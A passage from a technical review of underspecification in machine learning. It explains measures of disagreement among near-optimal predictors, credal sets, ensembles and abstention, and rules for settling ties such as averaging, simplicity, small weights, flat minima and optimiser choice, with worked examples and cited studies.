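discrepancy = max over f in S of (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Here f(xᵢ) is the predicted label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure disagreement about a case without converting probabilities into labels. They look for the single distribution q that best summarises the members' predictions, and for the weighting of members that makes this summary as poor as possible:

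C(x) = max over weights w, min over q, of Σ w_f · KL(p_f(x)‖q)

Rashomon capacity is 2 to the power C(x), with the Kullback–Leibler divergence computed using base-2 logarithms. It ranges from 1, when all members give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when every class gets probability 1 from some member. Hsu and Calmon show that, for any one case, a subset with no more members than there are classes is enough to determine the capacity.

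Suppose the near-optimal set consists of three classifiers, A, B and C, which predict "yes" above a probability of 0.5:

| Patient | True answer | A | B | C | Range | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 3 | yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 4 | no | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
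| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Classifiers A, B and C each misclassify one of the five patients, so they tie at 80% accuracy. With A as the baseline, B conflicts on patients 2 and 3, and C conflicts on patients 3 and 4. Three of the five patients therefore get a conflicting prediction from B or C, so ambiguity is 60%. Each classifier conflicts with A on two patients, so discrepancy is 40%.

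Discrepancy measures how many decisions could change if a hospital replaced its predictor with a tied one. Ambiguity measures how many patients' decisions depend on the choice of predictor, and it can't be lower than discrepancy. Neither measure counts the disagreement about patient 1, because all three probabilities are above 0.5, yet both would count probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 as a full conflict. The range and Rashomon capacity avoid this problem. Capacity also gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Patient 1's range of 0.15 gives a capacity of 1.03, while the same range centred on 0.5 would give only 1.01.

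### Relative likelihood

All these measures need a rule for deciding which predictors belong in the set. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, take theirs from classical statistics. The likelihood L(h) of a predictor h is the probability it gives to the observed labels, multiplied over all N training examples. They keep every predictor with

L(h) / L(best) ≥ α,

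where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. For a new input, each of these predictors gives a probability distribution over the possible labels, and together the distributions form a credal set.

They illustrate this with ten tosses of a fair coin that happen to give six heads. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. The relative likelihood of a fair coin is

0.5¹⁰ / (0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) = 0.82.

At α = 0.9, the credal set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67 and excludes the true value of 0.5. At α = 0.8, it runs from about 0.49 to 0.70 and includes the true value. Lowering α makes the set more likely to contain the truth but less informative.

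The threshold α is equivalent to a tolerance on training loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gives to the correct label, so its mean over the training data is −ln L(h)/N. Taking logarithms of the rule above and dividing by N gives

mean log loss of h ≤ lowest mean log loss + ln(1/α)/N.

At α = 0.8, the tolerance is 0.022 for ten coin tosses and 0.0000045 for 50,000 training images. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the relative likelihood of a fair coin is about two in a billion, so any ordinary threshold excludes it.

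This shrinking tolerance is reasonable if the aim is to learn which predictors the data rule out. A builder who sets ε at half a percentage point of accuracy wants to know which predictors are good enough to use, and there is no reason to shrink that ε as the data grow. Predictors that tie exactly for the best fit to the training data stay in the set at every α and every N.

The same value of α also corresponds to different confidence levels in models with different numbers of parameters. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) relates the threshold to Wilks' theorem, under which such a set is approximately a confidence region when there are enough data. For a model with one parameter, α = 0.8 corresponds to about 50% confidence, and 95% confidence requires α = 0.15. With ten parameters, 95% confidence requires α = 0.0001. Neural networks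 don't meet the theorem's usual conditions, partly because many settings of their weights give the same function, so this conversion from α to a confidence level doesn't apply to them.

### Training a credal ensemble

Nobody can list all the neural networks above a threshold, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble. Ordinary training makes every member fit as well as possible, so the members cluster around the best predictor and leave most of the set unexplored. The 2025 method spreads them out deliberately:

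1. Train one network as well as possible and record its likelihood on the training data.
2. Assign the other members evenly spaced targets between α and 1. With five members and α = 0.8, the other four get targets of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.
3. Before training each member, add a large constant (100 in the experiments) to its output for one class, choosing a different class for successive members. Each member starts out almost certain of its own class, so together they cover every possible answer.
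4. Train each member until its relative likelihood reaches its target, then stop.
5. For a new input, record the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within all these limits.

The last step makes the set somewhat larger than necessary. If two members predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the limits also allow (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is neither prediction nor a weighted average of them.

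To test such sets, researchers need to know the true distribution of labels for each input. Löhr and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled the same item, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. Coverage is the proportion of test items whose true distribution is in the credal set. Efficiency is 1 minus the average difference between the upper and lower limits on each label's probability, so a single distribution has an efficiency of 1, and a set that contains every distribution has an efficiency of 0.

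They also tested whether the sets were wider for unfamiliar inputs. Their uncertainty score is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. Entropy, −Σ p · log p, is higher when the probabilities are more even. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on images of house numbers. The detection figure below is the probability that a random house number has a higher score than a random CIFAR-10 image, and chance is 0.5. The sentence task, ChaosNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each ensemble had 20 members.

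| | Coverage, images | Efficiency, images | Coverage, sentences | Efficiency, sentences | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The last row shows results from taking the lowest and highest probabilities across 20 networks trained in the usual way. These results are close to those at α = 1.0 on images and α = 0.8 on sentences, so the new method's main benefit is that a builder can choose higher coverage by accepting wider sets.

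No single α was best for both coverage and detecting unfamiliar images. A low α widens the sets for familiar images as well, so unfamiliar ones no longer stand out. At α = 0.2, where coverage was highest, detection was little better than guessing.

Even the ordinary ensemble's range missed the human distribution for more than half of the images. Some of these misses come from noise in the human labels. About 51 people labelled each image, so the measured share for a label that 20% of all people would choose has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. An image also counts as a miss if even one class falls outside its range. Still, a builder can't assume that the range from 20 networks usually contains the truth.

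The thresholds in these experiments were probably much looser than the formula implies. At α = 0.8, the members trained to lower targets had accuracies of 86% to 91% on images, compared with 93.5% for the reference network. A difference of 0.0000045 in mean log loss could hardly explain that gap. If the training code compared average likelihoods per example instead of over the whole dataset, the tolerance would be ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, which fits the reported accuracies better. Many of these members would then fall outside a near-optimal set with a tolerance of one percentage point, and part of the spread would reflect poorer fit rather than underspecification.

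### Sets from a single trained network

Training 20 networks takes too much compute for the largest models. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) start from one trained network and ask how far they can distort its probabilities before the likelihood falls below α times its original value.

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds the same constant t to the score of class k on every training example, then finds the lowest and highest t that keep the likelihood above the limit. The likelihood has a single peak as t varies, so a computer can find both values quickly. If the network gives class k a probability p for a new input, a shift of t changes it to

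p·eᵗ / (p·eᵗ + 1 − p).

If t can range from −0.5 to 0.5, a probability of 0.8 becomes an interval from 0.71 to 0.87. The method repeats the search for every class.

On CIFAR-10, the single network took 36 minutes to train, compared with 3.5 hours for the 2025 method and almost 6 hours for an ordinary ensemble, each with ten members. On the same images, Hofman and colleagues obtained smaller sets than the 2025 method at high coverage. They also applied their method to models they could not retrain, including CLIP, which matches images to text, and TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. When they used the width of TabPFN's credal sets to choose which cases people should label next, its accuracy rose faster than with random choices.

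Detection of unfamiliar images was weaker, at 0.89 for house numbers with α = 0.95. This may be partly because the formula uses the same limits on t for every input, so the width of the interval depends only on the network's original probability. With the same limits, a probability of 0.999 becomes an interval from 0.998 to 0.999, whether the image is familiar or not. Hofman and colleagues report that BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, misclassified a melanoma with high confidence and a narrow credal set. Ordinary CLIP, which was less accurate overall on that dataset, classified it correctly with a wider set.

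Adding constants to the scores also produces only a small part of the near-optimal set. It cannot turn a classifier that relies on surgical ink into one that relies on the lesion, even if the two tie on training loss.

The 2026 paper on risk-averse decisions tries to make the sets respond to individual inputs. Löhr and colleagues first show the problem with images of blood cells. As they corrupted the images more severely, accuracy fell sharply, but the credal sets from earlier methods barely widened. Their alternative counts how much training data resembles the new input x. It compares the network's internal representation of x with those of the training examples and gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 according to similarity. The total weight e(x) acts as a local sample size, and the weighted share of each label gives a local estimate p̂. The credal set contains every distribution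 p with

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e(x).

This is the coin calculation with e(x) in place of N. If p̂ is 0.6 and α is 0.8, one similar example gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.87, ten give 0.49 to 0.70, as with the coin, and a thousand give 0.59 to 0.61. In the paper's tests, this method detected house numbers with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary ensemble, and it had a larger advantage on images more like the training data.

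The local method measures a shortage of similar examples, which is only one reason tied predictors disagree. It also relies on one network's representation to determine which examples are similar. If that representation mainly captures ink, an unmarked melanoma may be represented much like the many unmarked benign lesions in the training data, and the credal set will be narrow and wrong. Löhr and colleagues say the method's sensitivity to the representation needs closer study. They also acknowledge a wider objection to detection tests, that uncertainty about a label differs from uncertainty about whether an image came from another dataset.

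### Posteriors, deep ensembles and local ensembles

A Bayesian analysis gives each predictor in the set a weight. It starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible each predictor is before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. When predictors tie exactly, their likelihoods are equal, so their relative weights depend only on the prior.

In the earlier example, where the two inputs are always equal, many data points can establish that the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 2, but not what each one is. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior prediction for a new input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 then has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.4. If the prior standard deviation is 10, the prediction's standard deviation is 14. Adding a million more examples with equal inputs would not change either of the prediction's standard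 deviations.

One reason Löhr and colleagues give for using likelihood alone is that it doesn't require a prior. But in this example, if the weights can take any value, the tied predictions for the new input include every number. Restricting the weights to non-negative values narrows the range to between 2 and 6, but that restriction is also an assumption the data can't test.

Deep ensembles are simpler to build than a posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed training several networks from different random starts, averaging their probabilities and using the disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The training procedure in effect determines how much each kind of predictor counts, because the ensemble contains more of the kinds that training tends to produce. Deep ensembles did well in the detection tests above.

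Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2020), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, examine one trained network to estimate how much tied networks near it would disagree. Near the trained weights, a small change δ alters the training loss by about

½ · δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply it curves in each direction. Along a flat direction, the weights can change while the loss stays nearly level. The change in the prediction for an input x is about g(x)·δ, where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. The method measures the length of the part of g(x) that lies in the flat directions. A large value means that a change the training data can't detect would noticeably alter the prediction for x.

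In the example with two equal inputs, the flat direction raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the gradient is (3, 1), and its flat part has length (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the flat part is zero because all the tied predictors agree at that point. A large network has too many flat directions to compute one by one, so the method estimates the most sharply curved directions and removes the gradient's components along them.

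Local ensembles need no retraining and, unlike the shifted scores of Hofman and colleagues, can respond to what is unusual about an input. But they cover only the neighbourhood of one network, so they miss tied networks that work quite differently.

### When the spread misleads

A narrow range of predictions may only mean that the search missed near-optimal models that predict differently. Even when the search finds every near-optimal model, they can all give the same wrong answer. Under structural conflict, for example, every near-optimal classifier relies on ink, so they may all misclassify the same unmarked melanoma.

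The ImageNet results show how often tied predictors share an error. Two typical ResNet-50 copies were each right on about 76% of ordinary test photographs, and they gave different labels to 16%. At most one copy can be right when they disagree, so both were right on 68% to 76% of the photographs. They agreed on 84% in total, which means they gave the same wrong label to 8% to 16%. A builder who took agreement as a sign of safety would have missed all of these shared errors.

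A range can also be too wide to help. One that always ran from 0 to 1 would have perfect coverage but give no information. Löhr and colleagues applied their method to 310 MRI scans that radiologists had rated for quality, with two possible labels. At α = 0.2, the credal sets covered the radiologists' distribution for 80% of the test scans, but their average width was 0.74, the width of a range from 10% to 84%.

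A range also doesn't show which of its values is more likely. In the epidemic example, a health official who knows only that infections could peak at 1.5% or 30% of the population needs another rule to decide how many hospital beds to prepare. One option is to plan for the worst case in the set. Löhr and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. The driving program plans from past records that include only a few crossings of each hazardous square.

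If those records contain no crash, the best estimate of the crash rate is zero, and a program that uses this estimate takes the short route even when its objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With relative likelihood, a crash rate p remains plausible after k safe crossings if (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ α. At α = 0.1, any rate up to 37% is still plausible after five safe crossings. The program that planned for the worst plausible rate never crashed. But with so few records, it could also avoid a short route that was actually safe.

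Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that the sets also aren't guaranteed to contain the true distribution. They show what such a guarantee would make possible. Suppose a patient's credal set gives label A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, label B between 0.3 and 0.4, and label C at most 0.1. If the set is guaranteed to contain the true distribution, a doctor can report "A or B" and be right at least 90% of the time for such a patient.

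When the true distribution may be outside the set, a builder can check the method on held-out cases. Conformal prediction, a standard technique for this, scores how badly the true label fits the prediction in each held-out case. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th lowest score as a limit. For a new case, it reports every label that scores at or below that limit. The reported labels include the true one at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every type of patient.

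Javanmardi and colleagues adapt this approach to credal sets and aim for reliability on individual inputs, which requires held-out cases with known label distributions. The guarantees of both methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so they don't extend to a new hospital or camera, where tied predictors are most likely to disagree.

### Abstaining when members disagree

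A hospital can use the prediction when the members of the set agree and send the case to a doctor when they don't. In the table of five patients, the hospital would refer patients 2, 3 and 4, and the predictions for the other two would be correct. The share of referred cases equals the ambiguity, because both are the share of cases on which the members disagree.

If the two ResNet-50 copies abstained whenever they disagreed, they would still classify 84% of the photographs. The error rate on those would be between 10% and 19%, compared with 24% for one copy on all the photographs. Lockfisch and colleagues likewise found that, for their medical classifiers, a small ensemble that could abstain was an effective way to reduce arbitrary predictions.

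Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the ensemble grows. If 10% of the predictors in the near-optimal set disagree with the rest on a case, a random ensemble of five has a 41% chance of showing the disagreement, and one of 20 has an 88% chance. Searching the set for disagreement would lead to still more referrals, some of them because of a single odd predictor. To limit referrals, a builder can require agreement among, say, 90% of the members, but whether a case meets that threshold depends on how the builder sampled the set.

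Comparing labels can also trigger referrals for trivial differences, such as 0.49 and 0.51. Comparing the range of predictions with the probability at which the decision changes is often better. If a doctor orders a scan whenever the risk is above 10%, a range from 20% to 70% leads to a scan whichever predictor is right. A range from 8% to 12% is much narrower, but the decision depends on which predictor the hospital uses, so a doctor should look at the case.

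## General-purpose ways to settle a tie

A hospital that refers doubtful cases to a doctor still needs a predictor for the rest. If the predictor's builders know little about the conditions in which it will be used, they need a rule that works without that knowledge, such as averaging all the tied predictors or keeping the simplest. Many builders follow such a rule without deciding to, because their training algorithm returns some of the tied predictors far more often than others.

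### Averaging tied predictors

Averaging reduces error because the members' separate mistakes partly cancel. For a case with outcome y, let f̄ be the mean of the members' predictions f_k. Then

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (f_k − y)² − mean of (f_k − f̄)².

The last term measures how much the members disagree. It is never negative, so the squared error of the average can't exceed the mean squared error of the members. On held-out data, every member of the near-optimal set does nearly as well as the best, so an average that beats the typical member usually beats the best one too.

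On a stress test, the members' errors may differ widely, and their average can then beat the typical member while still being much worse than the best one. If two predictors have mean squared errors a and b, and their errors have mean zero and correlation r, their average has a mean squared error of (a + b + 2r√(ab))/4. If r = 0.6 and both predictors have a held-out mean squared error of 1, the average scores 0.8. If theirs are 1 and 5 on a stress test, with the same correlation, the average scores about 2.2, less than half the error of the worse predictor but more than twice that of the better one.

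D'Amour objects to averaging because all the tied predictors do well on held-out data but only some do well in new conditions, and an average includes the others too. The appendix of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tests this objection on the 50 copies of ResNet-50. D'Amour and his colleagues averaged the predictions of groups of different sizes and compared each average with the best single copy. Larger groups did better on both ordinary photographs and the stress tests. However, it took a larger group to beat the best copy on the stress tests, and the number of copies needed rose with the spread among them. On pixelated photographs, even the average of all 50 did not beat the best copy.

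This is unsurprising given the spreads reported earlier. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 0.25 percentage points for ordinary photographs, which a small group can easily gain, and about 5.4 points for pixelated ones.

The comparison favours selection in one respect, because identifying the copy that handles pixelation best requires labelled pixelated photographs. A builder who has none can use only the average or an arbitrary copy. The average is then the better choice, although running 50 networks takes 50 times the computation for each prediction. If such photographs are available, the builder can average only the predictors that meet the requirement, as the 2020 paper suggests.

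### Simplicity and the Rashomon ratio

An older rule is to choose the simplest member of the near-optimal set. This is useful only if the set contains a simple member, and researchers at Duke University have tried to establish when it does. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the size of the near-optimal set divided by the size of the whole model class. If a class contains a billion trees and a million are near-optimal, the ratio is 0.1%. For a class with continuous weights, the ratio compares volumes instead of counts, and the analyst may count some predictors more heavily than others, so the ratio depends partly on how the analyst measures size.

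The argument that a large near-optimal set contains a simple predictor relies on approximation. Suppose the set contains a complex predictor and every predictor within some distance of it. If a simpler class has a member within that distance, that member is near-optimal too. For example, suppose the true relation is 2x + 0.1x² plus noise with variance 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. Dropping the squared term raises the expected squared error from 1 to only 1.002, so a relative tolerance of 5% would include the straight line. If the noise variance were 0.0001, dropping the term would multiply the error by 21, and the straight line would be far outside the tolerance.

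#### How noise leads to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the ratio is often large for data about people. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of cases and random noise then flips 20% of the labels. Its error rate rises to 0.05 + 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 23%. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so the variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.18.

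A higher variance makes training loss a poorer guide to risk. For a near-optimal set R with a finite number of members |R|, Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member satisfies

risk − training loss ≤ (2/(3n)) · ln(|R|/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) · ln(|R|/δ) ),

where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the members. With 1,000 examples, a million members and δ = 0.05, raising σ² from 0.05 to 0.18 raises this limit from about 5 to 9 percentage points.

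An analyst who sees a large gap between training and validation error usually moves to a simpler model class, such as decision trees with fewer questions. Near-optimal predictors tend to make up a larger share of the simpler class. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are about 940 million trees of depth up to three and 8.4 × 10¹⁸ of depth up to four. The near-optimal set would have to grow about nine-billion-fold with the extra level to keep the same share.

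The bound gives only the largest gap to expect, and the move to a simpler class depends on analysts' habits, so the argument needs experimental evidence. When Semenova and colleagues added label noise of up to 25% to four datasets, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened for trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. They also found larger ratios for simpler classes in 19 datasets and proved the same for decision trees under certain assumptions.

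The 2019 study had already found a regular pattern in 52 public datasets, using trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. As the class grew, the lowest training loss first fell while the ratio rose or stayed about the same, then levelled off while the ratio fell. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest choosing the class at the turning point, which was often a good choice in their experiments. This sets the complexity of the class but does not break the ties within it. As a quick check, they also suggest running several standard algorithms. If these perform about equally well without overfitting, the near-optimal set may be large, and searching it for a simple member may be worthwhile.

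#### Where a simple member is likely

Rudin reports that, for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones. Her example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that included dispatchers' notes and cable data going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, a linear method, and the engineers' comments on the simpler model helped her team correct the data. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card. Such models include optimised decision trees and sums of curves, one for each variable.

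Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. Image labels have little randomness, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and large neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing. Even for tabular data, the tied models may not include a simple one. On two of the tabular datasets that Ewald and colleagues searched, no optimised sparse tree came within the tolerance of the best model.

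Semenova and colleagues show that label noise also tends to increase pattern diversity, the average number of cases on which two distinct sets of predictions from the near-optimal set differ. So in the problems most likely to have a simple solution, the choice among solutions also changes more individual predictions.

#### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A preference for simplicity can select the predictor that fails in use. In the skin lesion example, suppose the objective is the error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf of a decision tree. A tree that tests only for surgical ink has two leaves. If it misclassifies 10% of the photographs, its objective is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A tree that tests the lesion's border, colour and symmetry might have four leaves and misclassify 9%, for an objective of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The penalty favours the ink tree, even though it is less accurate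 on photographs from the same clinics and useless on unmarked moles.

Neural networks showed the same tendency on Teney and colleagues' collages, where they mostly relied on the simplest picture. What counts as simple also depends on how the data was prepared. For example, if the table has a column for how malignant the lesion looks, a tree can use the lesion itself with one split. Anyone reading a small tree can at least see when it relies on ink, which may not be true of a small network.

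### Small weights

Another common rule is to choose the solution with the smallest weights. Semenova and colleagues connect this rule to noise in the inputs. If independent noise with variance s² is added to every input of a linear predictor, the expected squared error rises by s² · Σw_j². Minimising the expected error on noisy inputs is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on squared weights.

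Gradient descent can lead to small weights even without a penalty on their size. In the earlier example, where the only training case has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and outcome 2, gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights by the same amount at each step. Training therefore ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The predictor chosen this way depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose x₂ is a length and the builder switches from centimetres to millimetres. The training case becomes x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, and the smallest weights that fit it are about 0.02 and 0.2. Converted back to centimetres, those weights are about 0.02 and 1.98, so the prediction now depends almost entirely on x₂. For the new input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 centimetre, the prediction falls from 4 to about 2, even though both predictors fit the same training data perfectly.

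D'Amour and his colleagues analyse the rule in a larger model, a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the outgoing weights. When the network has at least as many hidden units as there are training examples, many settings of the outgoing weights tie exactly, and the builder takes the smallest. The analysis covers the case where the network and dataset are very large and the outcome depends linearly on the inputs.

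Two such networks with different random hidden weights have practically the same risk, but their predictions differ about as much as that level of risk allows. D'Amour and his colleagues then shift every test input by the same small amount, in a direction chosen to increase one network's risk. That network's risk roughly triples, while the risk of a network with other random weights hardly changes. Simulations with 80 inputs, averaged over 50 repetitions, matched the formulas.

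The analysis shows that small weights leave each network with its own weak direction. The network's random hidden weights determine this direction, and testing on held-out data does not reveal it. The analysis doesn't show that another rule would do better, because every network in the comparison follows the small-weight rule. The threefold rise is a worst case, because in many dimensions a shift that arises for unrelated reasons would rarely line up with one network's weak direction. Miller and colleagues' classifiers stayed close to a line for the same reason.

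### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix H, introduced earlier for local ensembles, measures the curvature in the steepest direction. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual argument for flat minima, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made in 1997. Weights in a flat region can be specified less precisely, so they have a shorter description, and a solution with a shorter description should generalise better. Training on small random batches adds noise that makes it hard to settle in a sharp minimum. Some algorithms, such as SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), are designed to find flat regions.

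In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether flatness could separate tied language models. On simplified datasets, they produced models with the same pretraining loss by training past convergence, enlarging the model or changing the training algorithm. The models performed differently on later tasks, and flatness correlated strongly with that performance.

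Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the main objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. Take a network with a single ReLU unit, incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, and one training case with input 1 and outcome 1. For positive weights, the loss is (uv − 1)², and at any minimum the largest eigenvalue of H is

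2(u² + v²).

The sharpness is 4 when u = v = 1. Rescaling the unit to u = 5 and v = 1/5 raises the sharpness to about 50 without changing any prediction, so a builder would gain nothing by picking the flatter network.

The objection shows that raw sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes, but there could still be a useful correlation among networks from similar training runs if those runs leave the weights on similar scales. One remedy is to use a measure that rescaling can't change, such as the lowest sharpness among all rescaled versions of a network, which is 4 for both networks above.

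Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that flatness is also limited because it describes the neighbourhood of one minimum, while the near-optimal set may contain many separate minima, some of them sharp. It is undefined for decision trees, which have no continuous weights to vary.

The dispute was still open in 2025. Pascanu and colleagues still note questions about whether "flat" and "sharp" are defined clearly enough, especially for networks whose output does not change when their weights are rescaled. They add that research on flatness has focused on accuracy within the training distribution and neglected other properties of the solution.

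Recent evidence also suggests that measured flatness may partly reflect the size of the training steps. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't stay near that minimum. A step size of 0.05 therefore excludes curvatures above 40, while 0.005 excludes only those above 400. This limit is exact for simple gradient descent on a quadratic loss but approximate for real networks.

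In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested this on networks that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. They continued training a fitted network with a step size ten times smaller. Its largest eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, rose from about 29 to 85 while the loss kept falling. In a control run with the old step size, the eigenvalue stayed where it was. The network had looked flat because the old step size kept it out of sharper regions, not because it had reached the bottom of a flat minimum. The effect was clear for networks trained by simple gradient descent, but some other configurations responded weakly or not at all.

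### The optimiser as an unstated rule

An optimiser turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, Adam scales the step for each weight separately, and newer optimisers such as Muon adjust whole matrices of weights together. When many solutions fit the data, the optimiser affects which one training reaches, although builders mostly compare optimisers by speed. In the example with two equal inputs, making the steps for w₂ 100 times as large as those for w₁ would end training at (0.02, 1.98) instead of (1, 1), as the change of units did.

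#### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, even if those optimisers are somewhat slower. In one example, about forgetting, they trained small networks in turn on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different order. They trained each network with SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, starting from the same weights with each optimiser. Shampoo takes account of how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. Over ten seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy on all three versions at the end, and their internal representations used fewer dimensions.

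In a related test, networks were trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs.

Their other example is sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero. If an optimiser multiplies each step by the size of the weight it changes, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights stay small unless they have to grow for the loss to fall, and the builder can remove many of them afterwards with little effect on performance. However, training takes longer and needs careful tuning.

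Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method. They tuned each optimiser separately in the three-version task and stopped training according to test error, so the results don't come from a strict comparison of tied predictors. They answer the objection that a builder could get the same effect by rewriting the model by saying that changing the optimiser is sometimes easier. A developer fine-tuning a large pretrained model, for example, may be unable to change the architecture but can still choose the optimiser. But a builder who chooses an optimiser for sparsity or memory already knows what the application needs. The general-purpose version of the rule is to use the default optimiser, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the default leads to the best member of a tie.

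#### Equal error, different forecasts

Cortesi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of optimisers on a tie. They used S&P 500 share prices from 2000 to 2024 to forecast each share's volatility the next day. They trained four types of network with SGD, Adam and Muon, repeating each of the 12 combinations 13 times, and tested them on 564,795 held-out observations.

The average errors were close. After a correction for multiple testing, 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations showed no significant difference. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish a tie, so Cortesi and colleagues also tested whether each difference lay within a stated tolerance. They measured error as the squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, and typical values were about 0.58. The test for a tie was passed by 45 pairs at a tolerance of 0.010, 31 at 0.005, and none at 0.001.

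To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the random seed, they retrained all 12 combinations from the same three sets of initial weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as repeating the training with either optimiser alone. The exception was Adam against Muon in the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Overall, predictions under two optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical error.

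Cortesi and colleagues tuned settings such as the step size separately for each combination, so part of these effects may come from those settings rather than from the optimiser's formula. The unmatched runs also gave smaller ratios, ranging from 1.13 to 2.08 for Adam against Muon.

The differences affected trading. Cortesi and colleagues ranked shares by forecast volatility every day and formed portfolios from the groups. Two networks of the same type gave portfolios with almost the same return for the risk taken (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411, before trading costs), but one portfolio replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. An investor who pays for every trade would prefer the second. The simulation covers years the networks had trained on, so it illustrates a difference in behaviour but is poor evidence about profit.

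No optimiser was best for every type of network. SGD led to the least trading in two types and Muon in another, so a rule such as "always use Muon" would not have settled the tie well. A linear formula that combines past volatility over several horizons had the lowest average error, 0.567, compared with 0.575 for the best neural combination. This fits Rudin's claim about noisy problems, although the formula did well partly because of the horizons economists chose for it.

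#### Random choices within training

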